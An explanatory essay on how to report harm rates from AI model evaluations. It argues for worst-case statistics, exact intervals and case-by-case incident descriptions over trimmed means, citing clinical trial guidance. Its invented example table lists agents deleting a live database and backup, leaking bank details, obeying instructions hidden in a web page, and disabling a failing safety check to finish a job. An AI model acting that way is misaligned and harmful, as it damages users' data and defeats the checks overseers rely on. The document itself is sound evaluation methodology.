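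Because the simulation uses ordinary conversations, models seldom recognise it as a test. A detector model classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations, and the share for simulated conversations was much closer to that of real ones. This makes the measured rates of common misbehaviour more believable. But the simulation, like any other count, can miss very rare misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting the measured rates to account for it, as in stratified sampling.

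Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. Forecasts using WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### The average of the worst cases

Better sampling helps only if the published summary includes the severe cases it finds. One such summary is the average of the worst share of episodes, which banks call expected shortfall. For the worst 1% of n episodes,

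worst-1% mean = (sum of the k highest scores) / k, with k = n/100

In the invented set of 1,000 episodes, the ten that a 1% trim deletes have an average score of 14.5 and account for 88% of all the harm.

Model A, with 100 mild episodes, has a worst-1% mean of 1. Model B, which produced the 1,000 episodes and looked safer after trimming in the earlier comparison, has a worst-1% mean of 14.5.

The chosen share makes a large difference:

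| Share of episodes | Average severity of the worst |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 |
| 0.5% | 28 |
| 1% | 14.5 |
| 3% | 5.5 |
| 5% | 3.3 |

An evaluator should therefore fix the share before seeing the scores and use the same one for every model. The worst-1% mean also varies a lot between samples. It would be 4.6 if the single episode of severity 100 had been harmless, and 24.4 if a second such episode had replaced a mild one. The mean shows how severe the worst episodes in the sample were, but it can't include a kind of harm that the test never produced.

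### A report on the 1,000 episodes

A report on these episodes can start with the number at each severity, with exact 95% intervals:

| Severity score | Episodes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 970 | 97.0% | 95.7% to 98.0% |
| 1 | 25 | 2.5% | 1.6% to 3.7% |
| 10 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.11% to 1.02% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.0025% to 0.56% |
| Any harm | 30 | 3.0% | 2.0% to 4.3% |
| 10 or more | 5 | 0.5% | 0.16% to 1.16% |

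Since the scores take only four values, this table contains every score in the data set. A reader who prefers a trimmed mean, or a mean that weights severe harm differently, can calculate it from the counts. If the scale were finer, the evaluator could publish the individual scores in a separate file.

An evaluation report can then describe the severe episodes one by one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful format for this in its catalogue of 487 publicly reported failures and weaknesses of AI agents. Each record has a source, a supporting quotation and a permanent identifier, and marks missing information as missing. The records separate harm that someone suffered from harm that a researcher showed to be possible, and include whether an attacker triggered the event. Of the 487 records, 92 describe safety failures that no attacker triggered, whereas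 all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used test, involve an attacker.

Descriptions for the five severe episodes could look like this. The details are as invented as the scores.

| Episode | Severity | What the model did | Trigger | Result of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 100 | Deleted a company's live database and its only backup while freeing disk space | Ordinary request | Confirmed from system logs |
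| 87 | 10 | Emailed a customer's bank details to a stranger | Ordinary request | Confirmed |
| 340 | 10 | Paid a large invoice twice | Ordinary request | Confirmed |
| 655 | 10 | Followed instructions hidden in a web page and revealed a password | Attack | Confirmed |
| 902 | 10 | Turned off a failing safety check to finish a job | Ordinary request | Reviewers split between 1 and 10 |

The report should add that the company and its customers were simulated, so the scores describe the damage the same actions would cause in real use. Developers can learn what to fix from the descriptions, but not from a mean of 0.165. Readers can also use the descriptions to judge the severity scale, for example whether losing a database is ten times as bad as leaking a customer's bank details.

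Kumar and colleagues warn that their catalogue can't give failure rates, because nobody knows how many agent runs ended without an incident. About 38% of its records involve actual harm, but that share depends on which events people discovered and reported. An evaluation has both the severe cases and the total number of runs, so its report can describe those cases and give their rate.

The summary figures can then follow, with a note on what each one measures:

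| Figure | Value | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm, all episodes | 0.165 | 95% lower limit 0.047; 95% upper limit 0.64 if no score can exceed 100 |
| Mean harm if episode 902 scores 1 | 0.156 | Rate of severity 10 or more falls to 0.4% |
| Mean of the worst 1% | 14.5 | Includes all five severe episodes |
| Share of harm from the worst episode | 61% | Shows how much the mean depends on one case |
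| Median | 0 | Typical behaviour only |
| Mean after winsorising the top 1% | 0.030 | Typical behaviour only; reduces all five severe scores to 1 |

The two limits on mean harm each have a 5% chance of error, so together they form a 90% interval. The interval is wide because 1,000 episodes don't contain enough severe cases for a precise estimate. An evaluator who reports only the winsorised mean would hide both the severe harm and this uncertainty.

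The evaluator might open the report by stating that the model caused harm in 30 of 1,000 episodes and severe harm in 5, including one loss of a company's entire database. The robust figures belong lower down, where they can still be useful, for instance to show whether an update changed the model's everyday behaviour, as long as nobody mistakes them for estimates of total harm.

Intervals also prevent overconfident comparisons. Model A had no severe episodes in 1,000, so its interval is 0% to 0.37%, which overlaps with B's interval of 0.16% to 1.16%. Overlap alone doesn't show whether the two rates differ. If the models had the same rate of severe harm, all five cases would come from B only about 3% of the time, or 6% if we also count the chance of all five coming from A. That is fairly strong evidence that B is worse, and a good reason to run more episodes before estimating by how much.

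If the evaluator tested risky tasks more often than users request them, the report needs both the raw counts and the rates reweighted to match actual use. It also needs the time limit and the number of failed or excluded runs, because severe harm can go uncounted when a run fails, is excluded or is cut off.

### Clinical trials and official guidance

The international guideline for drug trials has separate rules for outliers and side effects. It asks researchers to analyse their results both with and without unresolved outliers. According to the US drug regulator's edition, calling a value an outlier is most convincing when there is a medical justification as well as a statistical one. The rule for handling outliers must not favour one treatment in advance. Trimming the top 1% of harm scores would fail the equivalent test for AI models, because it favours models whose harm is rare but severe.

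Under the guideline, researchers should report every adverse event, whether or not they think the treatment caused it. They normally include every patient who received at least one dose. Serious events, and events that lead patients to stop treatment, are especially important to record. An AI evaluator could similarly count every episode in which the model took at least one action, and list every severe event even if a software fault might have caused it.

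The guideline does let researchers leave mild events out of a rate to reduce background noise when patients have many symptoms anyway, as in psychiatric trials, as long as they explain and justify this. Upper trimming does the opposite, deleting the severe events and keeping the mild ones.

The guideline also treats statistical uncertainty differently for safety than for effectiveness. Most trials are too small to give conclusive evidence about side effects, so missing a real difference is usually a greater concern than raising a false alarm. The guideline recommends confidence intervals over significance tests for showing that a drug has no unacceptable harms, because the intervals show how imprecise the rates of uncommon events are. The upper confidence limit is the same for a trial with no deaths among 1,000 patients as for an AI evaluation with no severe harm in 1,000 episodes.

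A later addendum, FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), covers estimands, the exact definitions of what a trial should estimate. Trimming the most severe 1% of episodes changes the estimand from the average severity of all episodes to the average severity of the mildest 99%, which few readers of a safety report want to know.

Official guidance on AI evaluation is newer and less detailed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan, the UK and the United States. It advises evaluators to match the statistic to the purpose, such as mean accuracy for typical performance and "worst-case statistics for risk assessment". It also says that summary statistics aren't sufficient on their own, and that evaluators should keep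 full logs, report uncertainty, and read transcripts, especially those of failed runs and anomalous outputs.

That advice supports nearly every part of the report above, but it mainly covers tests of what models can do. It doesn't cover tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, tests of safeguards, or tests of agents, although the Network says that many of its practices also suit agents. Much of the evidence on severe harm comes from these excluded tests.

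The Network's guidance builds on a NIST draft about automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft until 31 March 2026 and describes the practices as voluntary. The Network also cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for evaluations that are reproducible and have internal and external validity. A trimmed mean can be reproducible, since anyone who applies the same rule to the same scores gets the same figure. But leaving the worst episodes out of a harm estimate makes it harder to claim external validity, which means that test results carry over to real conditions.
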